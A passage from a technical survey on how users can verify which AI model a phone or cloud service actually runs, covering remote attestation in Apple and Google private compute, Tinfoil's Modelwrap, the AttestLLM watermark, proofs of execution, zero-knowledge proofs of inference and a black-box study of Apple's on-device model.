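| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that a good machine should have | Apple, through its public log |
| Verifier | Compares the report with the reference values | Apple's software on the phone |
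| Relying party | Acts on the result | The phone, which sends the request or withholds it |

In its general form, an attestation has five steps:

1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. **Measurement.** The device gathers hashes of its software. It usually computed them while starting up, when each program hashed the next one before running it.
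3. **Report.** The hardware signs the hashes and the nonce with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with the reference values.
5. **Decision.** The relying party applies its own rules to the result.

The rules can be lax or strict. In *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI servers that uses chips anyone can buy, the client software goes ahead even if the processor's security status is "OutOfDate", though a stricter client would refuse.

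The nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the challenge, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one, but it doesn't show when the device took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that saves measurements while starting up and signs them only once it has a network connection. Similarly, a server that has been running for a month can sign a new report on month-old measurements.

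The report also has to belong to the machine that will do the work. Otherwise a company could attest one server and answer from another. To prevent this, the server in *OpenPcc* creates a pair of keys and puts this value in the report:

$$h = \mathrm{SHA512}(n \,\|\, k)$$

Here $n$ is the nonce, $k$ is the server's public key, and the bars mean that the server joins the two before hashing them. The client computes $h$ for itself, then encrypts the prompt with $k$, so only a server that holds the matching private key can read it. Getting a new report took about two seconds in the prototype, so the client reuses each one for about five minutes. The client's own checks took 1.5 milliseconds.

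### What phones attest

Apple's App Attest lets a developer's server check that a request comes from a genuine copy of the developer's app on a genuine Apple device. The phone's Secure Enclave creates a pair of keys for the app. Apple certifies the public key in a record that also identifies the app and includes the server's challenge. The app then signs its later requests with the private key. A game company might use this to reject requests from altered copies of its game.

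Android's Key Attestation lets a phone's secure hardware issue a certificate for a key when an app creates it. The certificate records how the phone protects the key, the phone's operating system version and security patch level, whether its owner has unlocked the startup software, and a hash of the system software that verified boot protects.

With Play Integrity, the developer receives a verdict from Google's servers on whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed and whether the phone meets Google's standard for a genuine device.

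As of 2025, none of these services had a field for a model's weights, but they could still cover a model indirectly. A verdict that an Android package is genuine should cover a model inside it, as the app's signature does. It wouldn't cover a model that arrives separately, such as one the app downloads itself or an update to Gemini Nano, so the developer would get the same verdict before and after such a model changed.

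The results also go to the wrong party if the owner doubts the maker. A bank wants to know whether a customer has tampered with the phone, so the phone reports to the bank. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use for AI, in which a manufacturer wants to keep the model secret on devices it has sold. The device must attest itself to the manufacturer's server before the server releases the model or its decryption key. They list "the customer themselves" among the possible attackers and add that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract the signing keys, since anyone who had them could forge reports.

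Phone owners can use Key Attestation through Auditor, an app from the GrapheneOS project that has one phone check a second phone's certificate. A successful check is evidence that the second phone started with the expected operating system, but it doesn't show which AI model an app runs.

### Apple's servers and their public log

In Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server attests to the software it is running, and the user's phone checks that attestation. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in Apple's public transparency log can decrypt it, according to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's first overview of the system. A server running unlisted software may receive the request but can't read it.

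Apple's AI servers run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, and they have no remote login that staff could use to add more. Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, so phones may rely on a release for up to 90 days before any outside researcher can examine it.

These promises are mostly about code, and it is unclear whether the attestation also identifies the weights. Apple commits to logging the measurements of "all code running on PCC" and to publishing the operating system, the applications and "all relevant executables". Weights are data that the executables read. The overview covers them in one sentence, which says that code and "model assets" have the same integrity protection as the system files on a Mac. That protection uses a tree of hashes, so it should detect a change to a model file on one server. That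 doesn't mean Apple logs the model's hash or gives outsiders the file.

Other documents suggest that the weights are private. The test environment that Apple offers researchers comes with "demonstration models", which would hardly be needed if the download included the production models. According to the list of contents that ConductAtlas recorded after a revision, Apple's security guide has a page on "cloud-distributed assets" that help manage a server's behaviour between restarts. If the weights are among those assets, Apple might be able to change a model without restarting the server, but the list doesn't specify what the assets are.

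Each request from the phone names a model, and a researcher could study the published software to learn how a server responds to that name. But the researcher would still need the model's weights, or a hash of them, to establish which model Apple had assigned to that name.

### The extension to Google Cloud

Since June 2026, Google's data centres have handled some of Apple's requests on machines that Apple doesn't make. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the machines' Nvidia chips, Intel processors that use TDX, and Titan, a security chip from Google. Apple still decides which software an iPhone will accept, and promises to publish all of it for inspection.

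The arrangement spreads the endorser's role among several companies. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the part of a system that a checker must trust without verifying, usually a key or program that the manufacturer fixed in a chip. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the system, to guard against someone secretly adding an altered machine.

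In June, Apple described these protections as "gradually ramping" up during a summer preview, so not all of them were in place at the start. Apple did not promise to log or publish model weights in the announcement or in the original overview.

Outside auditors have examined one part of the system, the process that prepares Apple's servers. Apple (2026) published a SOC 3 report on it, which is the short public form of an audit of a company's controls. The audit used criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality.

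### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs a similar service for phone features that need its larger Gemini models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the phone and the front server attest themselves to each other, and how the servers check one another before they handle any user data. The servers compare measurements with "internal reference values", so an outsider can't repeat that comparison.

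According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security company NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the phone's software contains a public key, and Keystore, an internal Google system, holds the private key. Keystore decrypts data for a front server only if that server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after verifying the server's attestation. In the terms of RFC 9334, Google's own systems are the verifier, and the phone accepts their result.

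Google publishes hashes of the service's application programs in a ledger before the programs handle requests. The ledger's description doesn't mention model weights, and the paper identifies the models only as "the latest Gemini models". Pixel owners can see in their phone's network logs when it used the service. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that it listed only programs Google had approved.

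Google hired ten NCC Group consultants, who spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 on the public report. The review did not cover the AMD technology that isolates the front servers or the phone apps that use the service. Anderson and colleagues found several weaknesses. One, in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, might let an attacker identify users from message timing, though they rated it hard to exploit. They concluded that the design strongly protects against a rogue employee, and that user data could be exposed only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it.

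That conclusion is about privacy. The consultants weren't trying to find out which Gemini model answers a request, and the safeguards they praised have little bearing on that question. A company that replaced a model for all its users would be acting as a whole organization.

### Weights that load after the launch

The hardware measures a server's launch state, meaning the software and settings it started with. It does not measure the running state, which is what the server holds in memory when it answers a prompt. A server usually reads the model's weights from a disk after its operating system has started, when the measurement is already finished. An operator could therefore start the server with approved software, load a smaller model, and still get the same attestation report.

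Commercial services with otherwise thorough attestation can have the same gap. Cohere, an AI company, says that a customer can learn from an attestation report for one of its hosted products that the hardware is genuine, its configuration is secure and it runs the expected code. This information identifies the model's weights only if the measured software contains or checks them.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from TEEs, published a design called Modelwrap that makes the software check them. It works as follows:

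1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, compares the files with the site's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image.
2. It builds a Merkle tree over the image and computes the root.
3. Tinfoil puts the root in the settings that Linux receives at startup. The hardware measures those settings along with the rest of the launch state.
4. When the AI software reads the weights, a Linux feature named `dm-verity` checks each block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the read fails.

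The hardware still measures nothing after launch, but its launch measurement now includes the hash of the weights that the server will load and the program that rejects any other weights.

The tree adds the usual 0.8% or so to the size of the model's image. Packing took five seconds for a small Gemma model (549 megabytes) and 13 minutes and 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 gigabytes). The larger slowdown comes the first time the server reads a model from a fast disk, which takes about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, `dm-verity` does no further checks and the model runs at full speed. These measurements are Tinfoil's own, and the company expects a newer version of Linux to speed up the disk reads by roughly 35%.

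It follows that the method offers no protection against changes to the weights in memory. For that, a user depends on the TEE's isolation.

A user can learn more from the root if the weights are public. Anyone can then download the same version of the model, run Modelwrap and compare roots. If the hardware is sound, a match is strong evidence that the server loaded those weights. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*, the company also keeps the expected hashes in a public file and records the measurements of each release in a transparency log, so users can see when it switches weights.

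With a private fine-tune, outsiders can't rebuild the image. Tinfoil points out that users can still confirm they are getting the same model every time. They would notice if the developer swapped it, whereas an iPhone developer can't detect a swap of Apple's system model. But users couldn't tell whether the model was a fine-tune of Llama, as the developer might claim, or of something else.

Attesting more often is another way to narrow the gap. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American research organisation, includes controls for AI workloads and a policy on how often to attest. Attesting more often helps only if the machine takes new measurements each time. If it signs its launch measurements again every hour, the verifier keeps receiving the same information.

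### Software that outsiders can't rebuild

A matching measurement ties a server to a published file but doesn't show what the file does. *OpenPcc* compares six existing designs and objects that outsiders can inspect Apple's server software but can't rebuild it, because Apple publishes only part of the source code and the build process. Dittmar and colleagues add that the compiled files are harder to interpret because they lack symbols, the names programmers give to parts of their code.

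To help people study the compiled software, Apple publishes the source code that creates and checks attestations, lets researchers modify and debug the server software, and pays for reports of flaws. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. Every published reward category is about protecting user data or the servers, so someone who discovered that Apple was serving a different model from the one it had named would qualify only if Apple counted this as a security problem.

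For Google's service, *OpenPcc* found neither the programs nor their source code available to the public. From the ledger of hashes, an outsider can see that Google has released a new program, but cannot hash or inspect the program itself.

A build that anyone could reproduce would answer the objection for code. Weights need a different remedy, because repeating the training would take the original data and enormous computing power, and might still produce slightly different weights. Modelwrap avoids the problem for open models by starting from weights the maker has already published.

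### Trust in whoever makes the chip

Every attestation requires the verifier to trust a manufacturer. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) acknowledges that confidential computing "requires a certain level of user trust". On Apple's own servers, Apple is the company being checked, but it also made the chip and certified its key. *OpenPcc* calls the guarantees "questionable" for this reason, and uses Intel and Nvidia hardware so that the company running the service doesn't also vouch for it.

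The paper's text describes Google as both the operator and the source of the hardware trust, but its comparison table gives Google the highest score for separating the two. The review by Anderson and colleagues supports the text on the hardware that matters most for the model, since Google designs and builds the TPUs that run Gemini, though AMD makes the chips that isolate the servers in front of them.

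Anderson and colleagues defend Google's design by arguing that somebody's hardware has to see the data. In theory, a server could compute on encrypted data without reading it, but they estimate that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than such methods can handle. *OpenPcc* cites one recent attempt that produced about 0.2 tokens per second. Apple takes a more practical approach on Google Cloud by requiring two independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat both to forge a report about the most sensitive components.

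Customers may still have to trust a cloud provider's attestation when its servers use another company's chips. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains that on its virtual machines with AMD SEV, the AMD hardware only encrypts memory, while a virtual security chip from Google signs the attestation. Customers therefore rely on Google, rather than AMD, to vouch for the software.

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, advises customers to use this technology only where the expected benefit exceeds the development cost, and to allow for the remaining risks. It also wants providers to make the entire trusted base (all the hardware and software on which security depends) open to attestation.

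### Physical access

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports that people with physical access to servers have extracted the keys that Intel's SGX uses to sign attestations. Chip vendors reply that their products' stated protections don't cover such attacks. But a remote user has no standard way to tell whether a server is in a guarded data centre or somewhere an attacker can physically reach it.

Apple counts physical attackers among the threats to Private Cloud Compute. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, fits a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks made before the server goes into service. It also hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests, so that an attacker who controlled one server couldn't steer a particular person's data to it.

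The last of these measures protects against attacks that target a particular person, but it would not stop an operator from giving everyone a cheaper model. Such an operator would also own the servers or rent them from a company that does, so the threat of physical access is harder to dismiss when verifying model identity than in most uses of a TEE.

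## How have researchers attested a model on the device itself?

A server with the right chips can keep a whole language model in hardware-protected memory. Phones have far less protected memory. Arm TrustZone, the TEE in many Android phones, provides 10 to 32 megabytes, according to *AttestLLM*. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, at least 125 times as much.

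One way around the limit is TEE-shielded inference, in which the phone loads a segment of the model's weights into the TEE's secure memory, runs it, and replaces it with the next. In *AttestLLM*'s tests on an Arm processor, this added an average of 473% to the time per token for 4-bit models and 626% for 8-bit models. A reply that normally took 10 seconds would take about 57 or 73 seconds, respectively. Much of the delay comes from switching between the secure and ordinary parts of the processor and copying data between them. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add in *Amulet* that the constant swapping prevents the phone from making full use of its graphics and AI chips.

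*TZ-LLM* (2025) addresses the memory limit by enlarging TrustZone's secure memory when the model needs it. Its design also lets the secure and ordinary parts of the system take turns using the phone's AI chip. If phones adopted this design, a whole model could run in isolation, but the owner would still need a signed report to learn which model it was.

### A watermark in every layer

Another approach leaves the model in ordinary memory and uses the TEE to inspect it. In 2019, Chen, Fu and colleagues introduced DeepAttest, which hid a watermark in a neural network and used a TEE to check for it. DeepAttest handled networks with millions of weights, used Intel's SGX instead of an Arm TEE, and required developers to add the watermark while training the network from scratch. *AttestLLM*, which shares a researcher with DeepAttest, extends the idea to already trained language models with billions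 of weights.

A language model consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and passes a new list to the next layer. *AttestLLM* hides part of a secret, device-specific string of bits in the activations of every layer, with an average of 20 bits per layer. The maker does this before shipping the device:

1. It decides how many bits each layer will carry. Layers whose activations reach higher peaks get fewer bits, because changing them does more harm to the model.
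2. It runs the model on 64 secret trigger texts and records the activations that enter each layer.
3. It adjusts each layer's weights slightly until a secret decoding table turns the layer's output into the right bits.
4. It quantizes the model and adjusts the weights again, because rounding damages the watermark.

The adjustment makes this quantity as small as possible for each layer:

$$\left|D\big(L'(a)\big) - b\right| + \alpha \lVert L' - L \rVert^2$$

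Here $L$ is the original layer, $L'$ is the adjusted one, $a$ is the recorded input, $D$ is the decoding table and $b$ is the layer's secret bits. The first term measures how far the decoded bits are from the secret ones. The second measures how far the weights have moved, and $\alpha$ sets how much this term counts.

The second round of adjustment was necessary. When the researchers watermarked a 1-billion-weight Llama model only before quantizing it to 4 bits, two of its 16 layers failed the check.

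### Checking the model while it writes

On the device, the model runs in ordinary memory at close to its usual speed. The TEE interrupts it at intervals:

1. After every 100 tokens, by default, the TEE requests a check and picks a few layers at random.
2. The device copies those layers into protected memory.
3. The TEE decrypts the recorded inputs for those layers, runs each layer on 16 of the trigger texts and decodes the bits.
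4. If every bit matches, the model carries on. If any bit is wrong, the TEE raises an alert and resets the device.

To check layer 20, the TEE starts from the recorded activations that should enter it, so it doesn't have to run the first 19 layers.

The prototype didn't fit into TrustZone's 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, so it used a protected virtual machine with 512 megabytes. Android's virtualization software isolates this virtual machine from the rest of the system.

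A dishonest reseller might show the TEE the right model while running a different one, or attach an adapter after a check. The hypervisor therefore monitors the running model's memory and blocks the model if that memory changes. A timer in the TEE also stops the program if a check doesn't happen on time. The researchers explain why their design should resist such attacks but don't report having tried any.

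### The chance of missing a change

Because the TEE samples only a few layers, it can miss an altered one. Suppose the model has $n$ layers, somebody has altered $t$ of them, and the TEE samples $k$ layers in each of $r$ rounds. The chance that every round misses every altered layer is

$$P = \left( \frac{\binom{n-t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \right)^{r}$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose $k$ layers, and the numerator counts the ways that avoid the altered ones. With 32 layers and 4 sampled per round, there are 35,960 possible samples. If someone has altered 4 layers, 20,475 of those samples avoid them all, so the chance of evasion in one round is about 57%.

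| Altered layers (of 32) | Chance of evasion after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 26% |
| 2 | 76% | 7% |
| 4 | 57% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 30% | 0.0005% |

Ten rounds correspond to 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words. If only one layer has changed, bringing the chance of evasion below 1% takes 35 rounds, or 3,500 tokens. Many phone features generate much less text than that, and a 50-token notification summary could be finished before the first check.

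The maker can check more often or sample more layers, but doing either reduces speed. *AttestLLM* suggests checking every 50 tokens where privacy is critical and every 200 to 500 tokens for chat.

The formula assumes that every altered layer fails its check. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on ToxicChat, a set of conversations for studying toxic language. When they changed four layers, exactly four failed. When they changed the whole model, about 85% of the decoded bits were still correct, but all 32 layers failed because the system requires a perfect match.

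The watermark distinguished a model from the one fine-tune of it that the researchers tested. It is less sensitive than a hash because it would miss a change too small to flip any of a layer's 20 or so watermark bits.

### Results

The researchers watermarked six models: Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Phi-4 with 15 billion. They tested each at 4 and 8 bits per weight. In all 12 cases, the software recovered 100% of the watermark's bits and every layer passed. In the same models without the watermark, 56% to 81% of the bits matched, and no layer passed.

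| Average added cost per token | 4-bit models | 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| Time, with *AttestLLM* | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Time, with the whole model in the TEE | 472.8% | 626.3% |
| Energy, with *AttestLLM* | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Energy, with the whole model in the TEE | 87.8% | 247.2% |

The test device ran Android 13 on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, which is close to a phone's hardware and software.

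The watermark seems to do little harm to the model. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 0.62% at 4 bits and 0.07% at 8 bits. These small differences may not be reliable, because the paper gives two perplexities, 10.92 and 9.91, for what it describes as the same watermarked 4-bit Llama model.

### Protection for the maker

*AttestLLM* assumes the operating system is trustworthy, because the hypervisor relies on it to identify which parts of memory hold the weights. The expected attacker is someone in the supply chain, such as a reseller who replaces the maker's model before selling the device. The maker wants to protect its reputation and stop people from running unapproved models on its hardware.

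If a second-hand phone's assistant still works, the buyer has some evidence that the previous owner didn't replace the model.

The system doesn't help an owner who doubts the maker. The maker chooses the watermark and keeps the trigger texts and decoding tables secret, so the owner can't repeat the check. The maker could watermark a smaller model than the one it advertised, and that model would pass the TEE's check. The phone either keeps running the model or resets, and the owner gets no signed report.

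### Proof of execution

*AttestLLM* checks the model between stretches of text, but doesn't produce evidence about any particular answer. Ordinary remote attestation doesn't either, since it "offers no guarantee over what the device subsequently computes" (*VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026). *VECODI* uses proof of execution, in which the hardware signs a record that a certain program ran from start to finish and produced a certain output.

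Their system, from June 2026, works on microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances. It runs a neural network as follows:

1. The secure part of the chip hashes the program and the model and compares the result with a stored value. It then locks both in memory so that other software can't change them.
2. A user sends a signed request to run the program.
3. The chip disables interrupts, the signals that let other software break in, and runs the program to the end.
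4. The secure part signs a record of the run.
5. A verifier checks the signature and compares the record with the program, model and output it expected.

Leaving out the model provider's public key, the record is

$$\mathrm{Sign}(F,\ u,\ m,\ x,\ y)$$

where $F$ is the program, $u$ is a counter that goes up with every run, $m$ identifies the model, $x$ is any public input, such as camera settings, and $y$ is the output. The counter stops anyone from passing off an old record as a new one. If the program takes a photograph and classifies it, the photograph stays out of the record. The verifier can confirm that the program read the camera and classified what it saw, without seeing the picture.

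Kiri and colleagues tested the system on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a microcontroller development board. It added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a run of just over a second. The secure memory of such chips is only tens of kilobytes, so the researchers kept the model and program out of it. Their design reduced the code that users must trust by 95.64% compared with earlier designs that put the neural network's program in the secure part.

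The method would be hard to use on a phone because it assumes a single-core chip that does nothing else during the run. A phone has several cores and must keep responding to taps and incoming calls while a model generates a long reply.

Kiri and colleagues also trust the company that supplies the model, reasoning that it can already choose the model and so gains nothing by forging a result. That assumption is reasonable for a factory that wants to detect malware in its sensors. It doesn't help an iPhone owner check whether Apple named its model accurately, because it presumes that Apple is honest.

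### Hashing the adapter and the prompt

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hash the base model and adapter together, because a hash of the base file alone misses any adapter. Duddu also worked on Laminator, which attests claims in model cards.

Duddu and He's aim in this September paper is different. They want several people to be able to question a model about private documents without seeing the documents. For example, a doctor might ask which record in someone else's database matches a patient's symptoms. The researchers trained an adapter that makes the model less likely to reveal private details. Everyone involved needs to know that this adapter was in use, so the TEE signs

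$$\sigma_M = \mathrm{Sign}\big(h(W),\ n\big)$$

where $W$ is the weights of the base model and adapter, $h$ is a hash and $n$ is the verifier's nonce. For each answer, the TEE signs another record:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(h(\pi,\ \sigma_{\mathrm{in}},\ \sigma_M,\ y),\ n\big)$$

The attestation covers the system prompt $\pi$, a signed hash of the private input $\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}$, the signed hash of the model, and the answer $y$. The system also attests a second model that checks answers for leaks and a third that rewrites answers when a leak is found.

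Unlike the systems for attesting safety tests, this one has records for both the system prompt and the filters, so a verifier could tell whether an operator had changed either without changing the main model. If the prompt is private, the verifier needs a hash of it that the prompt's owner published in advance.

The experiments ran on a server with an Intel TDX processor and an Nvidia H100. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds for Ministral-8B, OLMo-2-7B and gemma-2-9b, but the server does this only once, at startup, and reuses the result. In the document question-answering tests, signing the records with the hardware's own key added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Using a key created inside the TEE cut this to between 0.003% and 0.005%.

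A phone couldn't run this system as it stands. According to Mao and colleagues, most TEEs with large secure memories and protected graphics processors were for cloud servers as of 2025, and phones and laptops didn't have them.

### Systems that only hide the weights

Many papers about TEEs on phones describe ways to keep a model secret. Mao and colleagues' *Amulet*, for example, assumes the attacker is the phone's user, who controls the operating system and graphics chip and wants to copy the weights.

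The phone downloads an encrypted model, and its TEE attests itself to the company's server to get the decryption key. Inside the TEE, the phone disguises each table of weights $X$ by multiplying it by random tables on both sides:

$$\tilde{X} = P X Q$$

It then moves the disguised model to ordinary memory, where the graphics chip can run it. For each request, the TEE disguises the input and afterwards restores the real answer. Two exchanges with the TEE are enough, however many layers the model has. The disguised models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones, but were still eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE. The largest language model Mao and colleagues tried was GPT-2, which is much smaller than the models that Apple and Google put on phones.

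*Amulet* compares its system with 12 earlier ones by secrecy, accuracy, speed and how much of the model sits in the trusted execution environment (TEE). The comparison doesn't cover whether a user can find out which model ran. *Amulet*'s TEE can confirm that the model came from a trusted company, but the company still decides which model to send.

Hiding the weights also makes some outside checks harder. The hash of a disguised file won't match that of any public release, and two phones that disguised the same model with different random tables would hold different files.

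All these systems depend on the TEE's isolation, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways around such protections.

### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

With a cryptographic proof of inference, a user doesn't have to trust a chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights. For each answer it then supplies a proof that

$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

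where $y$ is the answer, $F$ is the model's calculation, $W$ is the committed weights, $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is a random seed that the company didn't choose. The user can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one such system. To produce a proof, the company's computer records the intermediate values of the calculation, about 600 billion of them for Qwen2.5-32B and a 16,384-token text. Checking each one would be slower than running the model again, so the system turns the record into polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false record would almost certainly fail. Solberg calculates an error probability of $2^{-103}$.

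The proof needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg proves a whole-number version of the model. On a set of Wikipedia text, this version's most likely next token differed from the original's 13.7% of the time, and it scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with the original's 83.2%. A user with a valid proof would know that the whole-number version had answered, but would still have to decide whether that version counts as Qwen2.5-32B.

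### The largest models proved so far

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a system that generates proofs of inference for Llama 4 Maverick, the largest language model in these papers. The model has about 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic released FlashProve in November, citing the risk that a routing service substitutes another model or an attacker alters the text on its way to the user.

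FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so a company could use them without revealing its model's weights. FlashProve's designers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

| Model | Hardware | Text proved | Average time per token |
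|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 32 processor threads | 16 tokens in 526 s | 33 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 0.023 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens in 84.7 s | 0.021 s |
| Llama 4 Maverick | One Nvidia H100 | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens at a time | 0.009 s |

The GPT-2 figures come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and the others from Solberg. GPT-2 Large has under a billion weights, yet its proof was by far the slowest per token, partly because it ran on an ordinary processor and covered a very short text. With smaller versions of GPT-2, increasing the text from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8, so a longer text would have lowered the average time per token.

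The figure of 111 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick makes FlashProve look faster than it would be for someone waiting for a reply. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows a 1,024-token text. At that speed, 24 such texts take about 221 seconds, or about 9 seconds per confirmed token if each text yields one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, also uses the phrase "intermediate progress", which is more accurate than the headline.

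Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices. They aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's secret weights. Solberg recommends the system for auditors of models whose weights are already public. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and costs 6.4 cents to produce.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the whole-number version by proving answers from a provider's usual software. The proofs are meant to cover the model, the hidden prompt and the amount of reasoning. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a phone, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

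Checks can be faster if the user accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B. In the paper's own method, the company commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a sampled path through the network, which the user checks in about 12 milliseconds. As with *AttestLLM*'s random layers, sampling can miss a change outside the sampled path.

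### Proofs on consumer devices

As of early December 2026, no phone, laptop or browser appears to use zero-knowledge proofs to identify its language model. Producing the proofs takes far more memory than a phone has. Solberg's system needed up to 188 gigabytes in the host computer and a graphics processor with about 100 gigabytes, and FlashProve needs about 260 gigabytes in the host.

Checking a proof is much easier than producing one. A single processor core took 19 seconds to check one of Solberg's 4,096-token proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, and Song reports checking one kind of 8-megabyte proof in about 10 milliseconds. A phone is therefore more likely to check proofs from a server than to produce its own.

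Users would also need to know which model a commitment stands for. Anyone can check this for public weights by recomputing Solberg's commitment from the released files, but if the weights are secret, as with a private fine-tune served through Tinfoil's Modelwrap, users would have to rely on the company to tell them which model it is.

A proof also doesn't show where the calculation took place. If a developer claimed that an app ran entirely on the phone, but the app sent prompts to a server running the same weights, the server's proof would be just as valid.

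## Can an outsider identify the model by observing it?

Attestation and proofs of inference work only if a company builds them into its product. In October 2026, Simon tried to identify Apple's larger on-device model without Apple's help. Apple's licence forbids taking its software apart, so Simon did not open model files, decompile anything, copy anything out of memory or turn off the Mac's system protection.

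That left the tools that come with macOS. One of them records which files a program reads, and at what positions, without showing the contents. Others report memory use, power use and system messages. Simon also sent prompts to the model with `fm`, a command in macOS 27 that any script can use. For comparison, he ran open-weight models on the same MacBook Pro.

### What Simon measured

| Observation | Result |
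|---|---|
| Memory in use two seconds after a long request | 2.0 GiB, including safety models (about 15 GiB for a similar open model built the usual way) |
| File of weights in flash storage | 4.95 GB |
| Weights that stay loaded | 636 MiB |
| Power, with the graphics processor idle | 4.2 watts while reading a prompt, 3.8 while writing |
| 20 math problems | Last of four models, using about a third of the energy of the best open one |
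| Tokenizer | The 262,144-entry vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 |

The file size helps estimate the compression level, which Apple hasn't published for this generation. If the file holds all 20 billion weights, as Simon's diagram indicates, it stores about 2 bits per weight. But 10 billion weights at 4 bits each would take up the same space, so the file size alone doesn't confirm Apple's count.

The system log showed that when an app calls the model through Apple's public interface, the Mac loads the base model and an adapter named for that interface. Apple's catalogue also lists a draft model for 135 uses. A draft model guesses the next few tokens for the main model to check. Simon explicitly assumes that Apple tunes each of its own features with a separate adapter. If that is right, a developer who tests the model through the public interface is testing a different fine-tune from the one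 behind Siri's dictation.

Simon put the results into a model card that gives the source of every line: Apple's statements, Simon's measurements, inferences from them, or third parties. The scripts and data are public, so another Mac owner can repeat the work instead of taking the card on trust, as they would a maker's own card. But the card mostly describes how the model runs, and many different sets of weights could run that way.

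### Whose tokenizer, and whose weights?

The tokenizer is the part of the card most relevant to Google's role. Apple's framework can count the tokens in a text before an app sends it, according to *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*. The same input always produces the same number of tokens, according to an answer in another forum thread, *FoundationModel, context length, and testing*. Gemma 3's tokenizer is public, so anyone can use it to count the tokens in the same text and compare the two counts.

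A matching token count on one short sentence would be weak evidence that two tokenizers are the same, but a long run of matches is unlikely to be a coincidence. If two unrelated tokenizers gave the same count for half of all short texts, they would agree on 30 independently chosen texts about once in a billion tries.

A matching vocabulary is good evidence that Apple used something of Google's, but not that it used Google's weights, because a vocabulary is only a list of text pieces and can exist without a model. *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)*, a page on Hugging Face, offers that list as a text file. A developer could use it to train a new model from random starting weights.

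Apple would have had a practical reason to use Google's tokenizer. A model that learns from another model's outputs can copy the probability the other model gave to every possible next token, not just the words it chose. This is simplest when both models have the same list of tokens. A Google tokenizer therefore fits well with Apple's account that it refined its models on Gemini's outputs. It fits equally well with the rival account that Apple started from Google's weights. A model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, so a developer who continues training it will usually keep the vocabulary.

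The match also can't show which Google model was involved. In the Google developer forum thread *I’m curious, will Google release Gemini’s Vocabulary of it’s Tokenizer?*, a reply told the asker to look at Gemma's vocabulary. This is weak evidence that the two model families share a vocabulary, but if they do, token counts can't distinguish them.

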